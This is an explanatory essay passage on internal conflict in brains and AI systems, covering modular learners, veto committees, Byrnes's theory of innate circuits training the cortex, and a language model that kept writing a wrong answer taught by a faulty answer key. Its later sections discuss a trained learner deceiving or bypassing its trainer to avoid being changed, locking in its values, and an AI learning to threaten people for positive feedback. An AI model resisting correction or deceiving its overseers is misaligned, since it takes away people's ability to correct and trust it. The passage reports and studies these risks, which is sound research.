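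Livnat and Pippenger point out that conflict can arise within a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective. A conflict between two parts of a brain therefore does not show that evolution favoured each part for its own sake, as it favours rival animals.

### A separate learner for each need

Animals have to satisfy several needs at once, and the action that satisfies one often neglects another. A designer of an artificial animal could give it one learner that tries to satisfy all its needs, or a separate learner for each. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) compares these designs in simulations of homeostasis, which means keeping bodily variables, such as temperature and hydration, at healthy levels.

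The experiments used deep reinforcement learning, in which the learner is a neural network. The modular agents were collections of subagents, each dedicated to one need, while the monolithic agents used a single measure of success that combined all the needs. Across a variety of environments, the modular agents satisfied their overall needs better than the monolithic ones. They also coped well when the environment changed, even as the number of conflicting needs increased.

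The agents with separate learners also explored without being made to. Designers often have to make a learner take random actions so that it does not settle too early on the first thing that works. An agent with separate learners may explore because different needs drive its behavior at different times. If it has found food but not water, the learner for water gains influence as the agent gets thirstier, and the agent leaves the food to look elsewhere. A single learner might stay near the food because its overall score there is tolerable.

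*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* attributes the other advantages partly to this exploration and partly to a more efficient way of representing the problem. Separate learners might be more efficient because they have fewer situations to learn about. If each of five needs can be low, medium or high, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A single learner may have to learn what to do in all of them, whereas five learners that each track one need have only 5 × 3 = 15 levels to learn about. A neural network does not have to learn each combination separately, so the real saving is probably smaller, but the number of combinations still triples with each new need.

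These advantages are in how the agent learns. A single learner with enough experience and a large enough network could in principle learn to imitate everything the modular agent does. The researchers built the modular agents out of separate learners, so their results do not show that a single learner would split into parts by itself. They do show that an agent can benefit from parts whose goals are narrower than its own. The water learner's goal does not include food, but the agent eats and drinks more successfully because it has such learners.

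How well this works depends on how the agent combines its parts. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a toy simulation in which an agent on a flat surface has several goals, such as reaching one of three green circles or avoiding a red one. At each step, the agent considers ten random moves and takes the one with the highest score on any single goal. A goal that has just been satisfied temporarily loses influence, so the agent travels from circle to circle. When the simulation instead adds up each move's scores on all the goals, the agent stops at a spot where no small move improves the total.

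Letting one goal win at each step also causes problems. If the agent's aversion to the red circle is strong enough, it never reaches a green circle nearby, though it would be satisfied if it got there. If a slightly attractive object follows it everywhere, as a smartphone might, it keeps zigzagging and returning to goals it has just satisfied. The post describes the work as playful and highly speculative, and the agent cannot learn, so the work is weak evidence about real brains. But the agent's mistakes look like weakness of will, even though all its goals are simple and none of its parts works against it.

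*Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* also tries to reduce the agent's inner conflict. It adds up the strength of all the goals the agent is ignoring at any moment, calls this total "suffering", and looks for a new goal that would minimise it. The most stable solution was an overwhelming aversion that made the agent run away from everything it wanted. Its other goals barely affected it from far away, so it had almost no conflict left. But it had also stopped achieving anything, which is a good reason not to judge a mind by how little its parts disagree.

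### Parts that each expect to get their way

Adding up the parts' ratings can work much better if the ratings cover the future as well as the next step. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) give each part its own reward and let it learn separately. Each part reports a Q-value for every action, which is the total reward it expects if the agent takes that action and then carries on. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum.

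Russell and Zimdars consider this better than a design in which the parts only recommend actions. For example, suppose one part values going left at 10, straight on at 9 and right at 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. If each part recommends only its favourite, the agent goes left or right and gets a total of 10. If they report their values, the agent can add them up and go straight on, for a total of 18.

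But the values have to be right, and this depends on what each part assumes about later choices. Two common learning methods make different assumptions. Both update a Q-value towards the reward the part has just received plus the value of what comes next:

- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the whole agent actually takes next.
- Q-learning uses the value of whichever next action would be best for the part that is learning.

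Russell and Zimdars show that the agent as a whole learns the best policy if every part uses Sarsa, but not if every part uses Q-learning. Q-learning works well for an agent with a single learner because that learner will be able to take the action it rates highest, while a part that shares control with others often won't be able to.

Suppose an agent with two parts can take either a safe option, which gives each part 6, or a risky one, which leads to a prize of 10 that only one part can have. A part that assumes it will control the later choice expects to get all 10.

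| Option | Part 1 expects | Part 2 expects | Sum | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Risky, if each part expects to win | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Risky, if each part expects to win half the time | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

If each part expects to win, the arbitrator compares 20 with 12 and chooses the risky option, which gives the agent 10. If each part expects to win half the time, the arbitrator compares 10 with 12 and correctly chooses the safe option. The prize does not have to be shared equally for this to work. If Part 1 always wins, accurate expectations are 10 and 0, which also add up to 10.

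The mistake always goes in the same direction. Write Q₁(a) and Q₂(a) for what the two parts would get from a later action a. The most the agent can get is the highest value of their sum, but parts that use Q-learning each report their own highest value, and:

max Q₁(a) + max Q₂(a) ≥ max [Q₁(a) + Q₂(a)]

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for both parts. In the illustration, the left side is 20 and the right side is 10. So an agent with such parts overrates situations where its parts will later disagree, and tends to seek out conflicts it would do better to avoid. A person makes a similar mistake when they book a week's holiday and look forward to both seven days of reading and seven days of sailing.

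The error comes from false information about what will control the agent later. Each part has its own reward, and so a narrower goal than the agent's, but the narrow goals do not cause the error, since parts with these same goals produce the best policy when they use Sarsa. Correcting the information is enough to fix the error, and no part has to pursue the others' goals.

### Committees in which every part has a veto

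A mind could also require its parts to agree before it changes anything. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth explored this idea in 2019, in response to a common argument about rational agents, which holds that an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising a single number, its utility. For example, if someone would pay a little to swap an apple for a pear, a pear for a plum and a plum for an apple, a trader could repeat the three swaps until they had no money left.

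Wentworth's counterexample in *Why Subagents?* is an agent choosing pizza. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either alone. It will not trade mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom, whereas an indifferent agent would be willing to make either trade. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning it does not rank some options against each other. These preferences never go in circles, so a trader cannot drain its money.

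A committee of two would behave the same way. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and either can veto a swap. If we write their scores as a pair, plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1) and both toppings are (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap only if it lowers neither score. It will move from cheese to either topping and from either topping to both, but never between pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth argues that for any preferences that don't go in circles, there is a committee of this kind that represents them, and that a finite number of options requires only a finite committee.

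The same approach can handle an agent whose preferences depend on its past. Wentworth gives the example of someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we count "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. Human choices also seem to depend heavily on what came before, so Wentworth suggests that people act roughly like a committee of parts, each maximising its own utility.

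This is doubtful, because a committee can reproduce the pizza eater's choices even if the pizza eater has no separate parts. Someone who just prefers to keep what is already on their plate would choose the same way. To show that an agent has separate parts, researchers have to look inside it. They did this by studying rats with damage to different areas of the striatum, where each kind of damage removed one form of control and left the other.

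A committee with vetoes also tends to do nothing when its members disagree, so it doesn't explain why people act against their better judgement. If every part of a smoker had to agree, the part that wants to quit could stop them from lighting up. One reader of Wentworth's post suggested that people who act this way are more like a tug-of-war between groups of parts. Another replied that only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision need to agree. This second idea fits more cases, but it is hard to test unless we know beforehand which parts are strong enough.

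### Why the committee might make a deal

Wentworth later decided that his original argument was wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he argues that parts with vetoes miss opportunities that would benefit all of them, and that they could do better by making a deal. His example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

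| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees to stop vetoing the first swap if David stops vetoing the second.

To see how both gain, suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. Without the deal, they keep what they have, so David's average utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. With the deal, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so David's average rises to (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and John's to (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

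The deal fails if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. If three quarters of the offers are pepperoni for anchovy, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25, so he should refuse the deal. Wentworth solves this by making the deal partly random. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one third, each kind of swap happens a quarter of the time. They then have anchovy as often as before, but a quarter of the time they have pepperoni, which they both prefer, instead of mushroom, so each gains 0.25 on average.

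If the parts keep making deals like this, their preferences eventually become complete, and the committee acts as one agent that maximises a single utility function. On this view, lasting conflict between parts that hold vetoes is a sign that something has prevented them from making a deal.

Many things could prevent such a deal. John and David have to agree roughly on which offers are likely, or they may not find terms that suit them both. They also have to think ahead to make the deal, but in the example they never think ahead when accepting or refusing a swap. Wentworth suggests that a process such as evolution or the training of a neural network could arrange the deal for them by changing their preferences in advance. But keeping to a deal probably also takes some computation, because the brain has to store the terms and apply them in the right situations. If the computation outweighs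 the deal's benefit, a limited brain could do better by leaving the conflict in place.

Parts that cannot make deals may get stuck in an arrangement that is not the best for them as a group. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes a model of a social network in which simple agents each maximise their own utility while constraining one another. Their conflicting interests generally prevent them from reaching the arrangement with the highest total utility. Livnat and Pippenger's result is compatible with this, because the best system possible under certain limits can still do worse than it could without those limits.

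Wentworth's second argument may also not apply to an agent without parts. John and David gain from their deal because each has his own utilities. An agent that does not rank mushroom against anchovy has no parts that could make such a deal. If it can foresee the possible offers, it may be able to avoid choosing a plan that is worse by its own standards while still leaving the two toppings unranked.

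The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to make it easier to design an AI system that lets people shut it down. Wentworth concludes that such a proposal has to get around his argument, because a system that gains by completing its preferences might not keep the gaps that make it safe.

### Genes whose interests differ

Livnat and Pippenger found that conflict can appear in a system with one purpose. But what helps one of an animal's genes spread can hinder another, so some of the animal's conflicts could have a deeper source. In genomic imprinting, whether a gene is active depends on which parent the animal inherited it from.

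When a mother has two children with different men, a gene that the first child inherited from her has a one in two chance of being in the second child too. A gene that the first child inherited from its father has no such chance, unless the two fathers are related. If demanding more milk would benefit the first child by 1 and harm the second by 3, the mother's gene gains 1 but loses an expected 3 × ½ = 1.5, a net loss. The father's gene gains 1 and loses nothing. Natural selection can therefore favour opposite effects from two genes in the same child.

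David Haig, an evolutionary biologist known for his work on imprinting, has wondered whether people might experience conflicts like this. In Edge's *Genomic Imprinting*, he notes that a difficult decision can take up a whole day, even when choosing either option quickly would be better. He suggests that this indecision may be a political argument within the mind between agents with different agendas, though he calls the idea very speculative.

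Saying that a gene has an interest means only that some effects help it to spread. The gene might produce those effects by changing the child's growth or appetite, so no part of the brain needs to have a matching goal. To support Haig's suggestion, researchers would have to find that genes from the two parents push the same decision in opposite directions. A person can also take all day to decide because the options are about equally good, or because they hope to learn something that would make the choice clear.

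### Whether training could produce conflicting parts

Designers gave the modular agents in the homeostasis simulations their separate parts, but a neural network could also develop separate parts during training. *Selection processes for subagents*, a 2022 post on an AI alignment forum, suggests several reasons why this might happen. The ideas are untested, and the post describes them as rough thoughts.

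A mind might contain conflicting parts because they let it respond faster. An animal that meets a predator and does not yet know how fast the predator is could prepare both to fight and to flee, then choose when it finds out. Preparing both at once takes more machinery but less time. The post proposes testing this in a neural network by withholding a crucial fact until the last layer, the final stage of the network's calculation. If the idea is right, the earlier layers should compute separate plans and the last layer should select one.

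Another reason is that training may find several small circuits more easily than one large circuit that does the same job. How much this matters would depend on how easily the task divides. A reader of the post suggests a simple test, having a network find the combined median of two groups with the same number of values. If the groups are 1, 2, 3 and 101, 102, 103, one circuit can find the largest number in the first group and another the smallest in the second, and the median is halfway between them, at 52. If the groups overlap, the network has to compare numbers across them, and separate circuits are less useful.

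A network might also develop parts by learning to predict people. To predict how a group will settle a dispute, it could simulate several agents with different aims, and those simulations might come to influence its own choices. The post also suggests that parts could arise because a network faces different goals at different times, or because parts that look for flaws in each other's work improve its performance.

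Not all of these processes would produce parts with goals. The circuits in the median task have separate jobs, but neither has a goal. Even the plans for fighting and fleeing could both serve the same goal of staying alive. Finding separate circuits in a network would therefore not by itself show that it contains conflicting goals.

Another reader suggests that inner conflict does not require separate parts. Nobody can hold an entire future in mind at once, so we like or dislike thoughts about particular aspects of it. A person may find the idea of a party attractive while thinking about their friends and unpleasant while thinking about the journey home. The same system could be evaluating both thoughts, although it is natural to describe this as one part that wants to go and another that wants to stay in.

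## How innate circuits train learned goals and can lose control of them

Each learner in the homeostasis simulations was given its own need to satisfy. In a brain, one part may instead set the goals of another. Byrnes thinks the cortex forms goals that the innate circuits training it cannot represent. If he is right, an urge and the resolution to resist it may have the same origin, and the cortex may become able to resist further training.

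Byrnes calls the two parts the steering subsystem and the learning subsystem in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI that he last revised in January 2026. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns "from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless early in life and improve only through experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It produces reactions that the genome specifies, such as goosebumps in the cold, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. Squirrels and humans may have similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's might reward social status.

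### A spider in the corner of the eye

*Inner alignment in the brain* (Byrnes, 2020) uses the fear of spiders as its main example. Besides the visual cortex, humans have a second visual system, the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. When something small and dark scuttles past, this system makes the person look towards it and flinch, and their heart speeds up. Meanwhile, the cortex recognises a spider, registers the pounding heart and learns to associate the two. Later, just thinking of a spider can make the heart race. This helps someone who knows that a poisonous spider is nearby to prepare before seeing it.

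Byrnes admits that he has no good evidence that the midbrain detects spiders. In one study, researchers showed pictures of spiders to a person with blindsight, whose midbrain visual system still worked, and nothing happened. Byrnes thinks the spider has to move, but he bases this mainly on introspection. He adds that if the example is wrong, he would be so confused that the whole article would probably be garbage.

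That seems too pessimistic, because the mechanism could exist for other threats even if spiders are a poor example. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, such as a swooping bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. People with blindsight also react to some threats they cannot consciously see.

Byrnes distinguishes these innate reactions from emotions. He imagines dozens or hundreds of such reactions, including one to a spider at the edge of vision and another to looking over a precipice. These two involve different movements and bodily changes, but the cortex may learn to label both "fear". He takes this view of emotion words from Barrett, though he expects she would reject most of his post.

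### Why an innate circuit cannot point at a concept

Even if it would help people to fear debt, the genome could not specify the simplest mechanism for this, a nerve fibre from the neurons that encode debt to a circuit that produces dread. People learn what debt is during their lives, and the location of the neurons that will encode it is not predictable. Byrnes is confident of this only for individual neurons. The general region is easier to predict, since simple visual patterns, for example, tend to be encoded in the areas that receive signals from the eyes.

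The same difficulty explains why a mouse needs two visual systems. Its visual cortex may learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but the genome cannot connect the right neurons to the circuit for running away, because their location is not fixed in advance. The innate detector therefore has to be outside the cortex and have its own input from the eyes. The neuroscientist David Linden treats this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would deliberately give an artificial brain both systems.

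An essay in Asterisk, by a researcher sympathetic to Byrnes's theory, gives a more human example. The writer makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feels ashamed. The steering subsystem presumably contributes to this feeling, but it has no representation of scientists or admiration, so some indirect link must connect what he has learned about scientists to an innate capacity for shame.

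### Three attempts to explain the link

The cortex could predict a reaction without causing it. When it sees a spider, it could predict stress hormones just as accurately if it left their release to the midbrain, just as a person who expects someone else to lift their limp arm can predict the movement without making it. Byrnes first thought that prediction alone might be enough, because the prediction makes itself true if the same activity that encodes it also releases the hormones.

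So the 2020 post proposed that when the innate circuits call for a reaction, they reward the cortex with dopamine if the reaction has already begun. A cortex that released stress hormones before the midbrain detected the spider would then get more dopamine than one that merely expected the hormones. In June 2021, Byrnes added a note saying that this was wrong too.

His third explanation uses supervised learning, in which a learner guesses and then receives the correct answer. A reward indicates only how well things went, whereas a supervisory signal indicates which output should have been different. If a ball hits someone in the face, the signal indicates that the output for flinching should have been on a moment earlier. *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* (2021) proposes that parts of the amygdala and prefrontal cortex contain dozens to hundreds of circuits that learn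 this way. Each sends its output down to the hypothalamus and brainstem and receives its own dopamine signal from them. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* also describes two kinds of circuit that learn from rewards, one from general rewards such as food and the other from rewards tailored to a particular part of the brain. Byrnes has since said that much of the anatomy in the second post was wrong, but he still defends the idea of several training signals.

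He now calls the predicting circuits Thought Assessors. According to Asterisk, each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do, such as produce goosebumps or tears. Connections that improve the prediction persist, and the others weaken.

In this simplified example with invented numbers, a Thought Assessor predicts a flinch by adding up the weights of all active concepts. Every weight starts at 0, and after each event, the weights of the active concepts change by a quarter of the prediction error. A woman sees a spider in her bathroom and flinches. The prediction was 0 and the flinch counts as 1, so the weights of "spider" and "bathroom" both rise to 0.25. The next day, the bathroom is empty and she does not flinch. The prediction was 0.25, so the weight of "bathroom" falls to about 0.19, while "spider"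 stays at 0.25. If these two experiences keep alternating, "spider" approaches 1 and "bathroom" approaches 0. The thought of a spider now predicts a flinch wherever she is. The genome only had to provide the flinch, the assessor and the correction signal, and did not have to specify which neurons would encode spiders.

Predicting a flinch does not have to cause one. In 2020, Byrnes linked the cortex directly to the release of hormones. A year later, he wrote that the cortex instead sends a recommendation to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which may or may not follow it. If they always followed it, every predicted flinch would happen, the prediction would always seem correct, and a groundless fear could never fade.

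The link also gives innate circuits some access to what a person is thinking. If the cortex starts to produce the bodily changes of the spider reaction when no spider is in view, the steering subsystem can respond to them, even though it has no concept of a spider. Byrnes suspects that social emotions depend on this access, because they require innate circuits to respond to thoughts about other people. He also uses it to explain how people overcome a fear. The cortex might learn to trigger an innate "I am safe and calm" reaction just as the spider reaction begins. That would fit the evidence from exposure therapy that the old fear often remains, masked by a newer memory, though Byrnes thinks the spider reaction itself may weaken too.

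The best evidence for part of this theory comes from songbirds. Asterisk describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the remembered song, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This fits the idea of many separate training signals.

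Researchers provided a third, weaker piece of evidence in 2023, when they reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions contained many specialised rules for training the rest of the brain. But they also regulate breathing, temperature and other bodily functions, which might need many specialised cells anyway. None of this evidence shows that human brains contain Thought Assessors, and the Asterisk essay says that the theory's details are far from validated.

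### Where endorsed goals come from

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. He rejects the idea that the steering subsystem is the source of our urges and the learning subsystem is the source of our better judgement.

One of his arguments uses MuZero, a program that learns to play games from rewards. If its reward is always 0, it will make random moves forever and never start to fight for justice. He also points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, as well as groups that control aggression. He expects the same in humans.

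The MuZero argument shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward before it will pursue anything, but not how closely its later goals will resemble that reward. Byrnes agrees that the relationship is complicated. A goal such as getting out of debt depends on innate drives and a lot of learned knowledge, and no circuit in the hypothalamus corresponds to it.

Byrnes thinks many of our social goals come from what he calls Approval Reward. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, this reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If the other person seems to feel good, we feel good too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes explains how it could lead to pride. Someone can imagine what an admired friend, or even a cartoon character, would think of them,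 and the thought is rewarding even when they are alone.

A man who has decided to lose weight turns down a sandwich although he is hungry. When he is short of food, his steering subsystem makes him feel hungry and starts to reward his cortex for getting food. But his resolve may also depend on innate rewards, perhaps through pride in his self-control or the hope that others will admire him. If so, the steering subsystem contributes to both sides of the conflict. His hunger also correctly reflects that he has eaten less than his body needs to maintain its weight, so it does not come from missing information.

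### What neuroscientists dispute

The central difficulty depends on the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter of this claim, and thinks Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build theories of the cortex, would probably agree with most of it. He expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and from cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. These critics hold that the cortex has innate structure for particular kinds of thinking. Others describe evolution as a kind of pretraining that gives the cortex useful abilities from the start.

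If these critics are right, the genome could sometimes connect an instinct directly to a concept, because it would have some control over where the brain stores the concept. Innate circuits could then specify some goals more precisely than Byrnes thinks. But connecting instincts to recent concepts, such as mortgages, would still be difficult, because evolution has had no time to influence where the brain stores them.

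Researchers also disagree about what dopamine does. A common view is that fast changes in dopamine signal errors in predicting reward, while slow changes affect motivation. *What does dopamine mean?* (Berke, 2018) reviews evidence that dopamine also conveys motivational value and promotes movement over very short periods. A burst of dopamine might therefore train a circuit, prompt an action or do both. This makes Byrnes's theory harder to test by recording dopamine neurons, because what looks like a training signal may also immediately affect behaviour.

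Byrnes acknowledges that his two subsystems resemble the discredited triune brain, but he argues that both have existed since the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago. He sees a sign of the same arrangement in fruit flies, where smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to another region, the lateral horn.

He has also moved the boundary between the innate circuits and the part of the brain they train. In 2020, he grouped the amygdala with the innate circuits. He now considers that a mistake and places it in the part they train. The change fits the amygdala's role in learning about threats, but it also shows how uncertain the anatomy is, because many people think of the amygdala as the source of innate fear.

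### When the learner becomes stronger than its trainer

A reader of the 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, objected that the arrangement works only while the two parts have roughly the right relative strength. If the cortex became much more capable, it could probably deceive or bypass the circuits that train it, either to get more reward or to avoid being changed. The reader would therefore worry if anyone built an AI system this way.

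Byrnes replied that he worried about this too. He expected that, without careful effort, the learner would keep whatever values it had when it became clever enough to undermine its trainer.

Byrnes suggested two ways to prevent this. Designers could build a trainer more complex than a brainstem, such as many copies of AI systems that are less powerful than the learner but run faster, with tools for inspecting it. They could also try to give the learner, from the start, a motivation not to undermine its training. Byrnes was not at all confident that either would work. The learner might reinterpret that motivation as its understanding of the world changed, which he called his standard example of a safety problem that might have no solution.

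Human brains do not settle whether a trainer can keep control of a more capable learner. A human cortex can plan far better than a brainstem, yet clever people still get hungry. One likely reason is that planning ability does not give the cortex access to the circuits that produce hunger. Byrnes points out in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that brain surgery is much harder than changing an AI system's code. An artificial learner that could edit its own training process might bypass it long before its advantage over its trainer matched our cortex's advantage over our brainstem.

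People can still avoid some training by avoiding the experiences that would change them. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. If he had smoked, the rewards of nicotine might have given him a strong desire for cigarettes. He also imagines a man who is years into a campaign for nuclear disarmament and turns down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. Even if the man expects to enjoy the drug, he refuses it because he would abandon the campaign once he was content.

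This reasoning applies to almost any goal about the distant future, since an agent is more likely to achieve such a goal if it keeps wanting it. Byrnes treats this as a strong default, not a certainty. People are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, though perhaps partly because they had no choice. An agent with several desires might also accept a change to one of them for the sake of another.

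Whether locked-in values are a failure depends on whose side we take. Another reader pointed out that AI designers want the learner to keep to the goals they trained into it, whereas people usually identify with their learned goals and want those to win. Byrnes partly disagreed. He is delighted when he tries a new food and comes to like it, but he would avoid reading nihilistic philosophers if he thought they might stop him from caring about the future.

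### Whether to keep changing the learner's desires

Byrnes's 2025 post explains why it is also dangerous to keep training a learner for as long as possible, which might seem safer than locking in its values. He distinguishes learning that changes beliefs, such as hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, from learning that changes desires, such as trying a new activity and enjoying it. The longer the second kind continues, the more closely the learner's desires match the reward, including any mistakes in it. For example, an AI system rewarded with people's positive feedback might eventually learn to threaten them until they give it.

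Designers could stop this second kind of learning at some point and let the system keep learning facts. But its desires would then depend on the concepts it had when those desires formed. As technology and the system's understanding changed, those concepts might no longer refer to what the designers had meant.

In his July 2026 post, Byrnes writes that he had been going back and forth between these options because both seem unacceptable. He now thinks that if we have to choose, we should mostly let desires keep changing, as people's do. He hopes an AI system with good values would use its foresight to protect the most important ones.

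The 2026 post also corrects a mistake in his earlier explanation of human kindness. The 2025 post imagines an all-powerful being who offers a man a small bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that will destroy a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but the man refuses because thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. A system whose rewards depended only on its visible behaviour would have no such reason to refuse, since nobody would catch it.

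In 2025, Byrnes attributed part of this difference to a pause in learning. He proposed that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are present and stops updating what it has learned when they are absent, so harming distant strangers never teaches someone not to care about them. He now thinks kindness depends on the reward responding to beliefs, such as the man's belief about whether the aliens are happy, rather than on the pause. He says a pause by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion.

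If this is right, innate circuits keep some control over a much cleverer cortex by rewarding and punishing thoughts as well as actions. Hiding a thought from a circuit that responds to thoughts is harder than hiding an action from other people, but the cortex could still learn to avoid the thought. Byrnes notes that people do this when they shut out someone else's suffering because paying attention to it feels bad.

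### Three readings of a diet

Alignment researchers describe the relationship between innate rewards and learned goals in at least three ways. The example of the man who turns down the sandwich shows where these descriptions differ.

Hubinger and colleagues popularised the idea of **inner misalignment** in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which considers what happens when training produces a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. The man plans his meals around a goal that conflicts with his reward for eating, but this does not show that he is misaligned, because food is only one source of reward. Suppose the sandwich would give him 3 units of reward and pride in refusing it gives him 4. His total reward then favours refusing, so his goal does not conflict with his training signal. To show misalignment, we would have to find that he keeps to the diet even when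 the total favours eating.

The diet looked misaligned when we treated the brain's own reward as the trainer, but that may change if we count evolution as the trainer. Byrnes points out that the 2019 paper considers an outer search that selects the whole system, including any reward function inside it, much as evolution selected both the human cortex and the circuits that reward it. The diet may help a person survive and reproduce, while a strong appetite may do harm where food is always plentiful. In that case, hunger is the part that fails to serve the trainer's purpose.

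**Subsystem alignment.** In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use this term for the problem of building an agent whose parts do not work against each other. On this reading, what matters is how the man's hunger and his plans affect each other, regardless of which trained the other. Hunger draws his attention to food, and he responds by keeping no biscuits in the house and shopping only after meals. This describes the conflict well and raises the reader's question about relative strength. The diet would fail if his hunger became much stronger, and he might starve if his planning became so powerful that he could switch off hunger completely. An arrangement that is safe only while neither part wins is fragile. However, we cannot tell from this reading whether he should eat the sandwich.

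Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed shard theory in 2022, reject the assumption that a learner's values ought to copy its reward. They think a reward strengthens whatever processes in the brain led to it, especially in similar situations. The result is a collection of learned influences, or shards, each active in some situations and not others. They don't regard these shards as failed attempts to maximise reward. Past praise and good health may have strengthened one shard in the man, which becomes active when he thinks about his doctor, and past meals may have strengthened another, which becomes active when he smells bread.

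Shard theory makes the most specific prediction of the three. The man's choices should depend heavily on his surroundings, so he should keep to the diet easily at the clinic and struggle outside the bakery. But a Pavlovian response to the smell of food would have the same effect, so this prediction does not distinguish shard theory from the explanations in earlier sections. Shard theory also needs more than past rewards to explain why the salt-deprived rats approached a lever that had only ever predicted a disgusting taste.

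The readings differ most over an agent that avoids further training. Suppose the man stays away from the bakery because he knows that each cake he eats will make him want the next one more. If we treat the reward for eating as the target, he is preventing his training from finishing. On shard theory, he is protecting something he values from a desire for cake that he does not want to strengthen. Byrnes takes a similar view of AI systems that avoid experiences which would change their desires. For the programmers, this avoidance is good if the system already wants what they hoped, and bad if it prevents them from correcting the system.

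## Conflicts inside trained AI models

Byrnes's theory describes brains and AI systems that people might one day build to resemble them, but today's language models learn differently. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing. They then train it to act as an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which might reward it for answering a maths problem correctly. No one gives it a separate part with needs of its own. Even so, these models sometimes work out one thing and do another, and researchers can examine their internal computations to find out why.

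### A model that kept writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of its language model Claude Opus 4.6, describes an unusually clear case of conflict inside a model. During training, the model had to find the area of a triangle. Its working led to −½S = −12, where S is the area, so S is 24. But the model wrote 48. It checked, got 24 again, and then gave 48 as the answer again. It wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident, corrected itself in capital letters and suggested that a demon had possessed it. In the answer it submitted, it explained that multiplying both sides by −2 gives 24, and then stated that the area was 48.

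Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". It often happened on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. Here the key listed 48, so the model had earned more reward for the wrong answer than for the right one.

Training could have raised the reward on this problem by making the model worse at algebra, but that would have lowered its reward on many other problems. Associating this problem with the number 48 did not lower the reward elsewhere. The model could therefore keep its ability to do the algebra and acquire a strong tendency to ignore the result.

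A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two could produce thrashing. Suppose the algebra adds 4 to the model's score for writing "24", and what it has stored about the problem adds s to its score for writing "48". Using the logistic function from the pigeon model, the probability that it writes 24 is:

p(24) = σ(4 − s)

If s is 0, the model writes 24 about 98% of the time. Each reward for 48 increases s. When s reaches 4, the model is equally likely to write either number, and when s reaches 6, it writes 24 only 12% of the time. If a model with s at 4 states its answer five times, it has about a 3% chance of getting it right every time. Checking the algebra doesn't help, because the model has already done it correctly. In a real model, each 48 also becomes part of the text the model reads before writing the next token, which may make another 48 more likely.

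### Where the 48 came from

Anthropic looked for the source of the 48 in two ways. It first used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that researchers can identify with a concept or tendency. The graph led from the model's answer back to a feature that promotes writing "48", and this feature was already active while the model read the problem.

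The second method was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. Anthropic applied it to the activity at one token of the problem statement. The oracle's output described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

The feature became active before the model had calculated anything, so a slip in the algebra would not explain its activation. The response also meets Turner and Balleine's requirement that a cue control it, and here the cue seems to be the problem itself.

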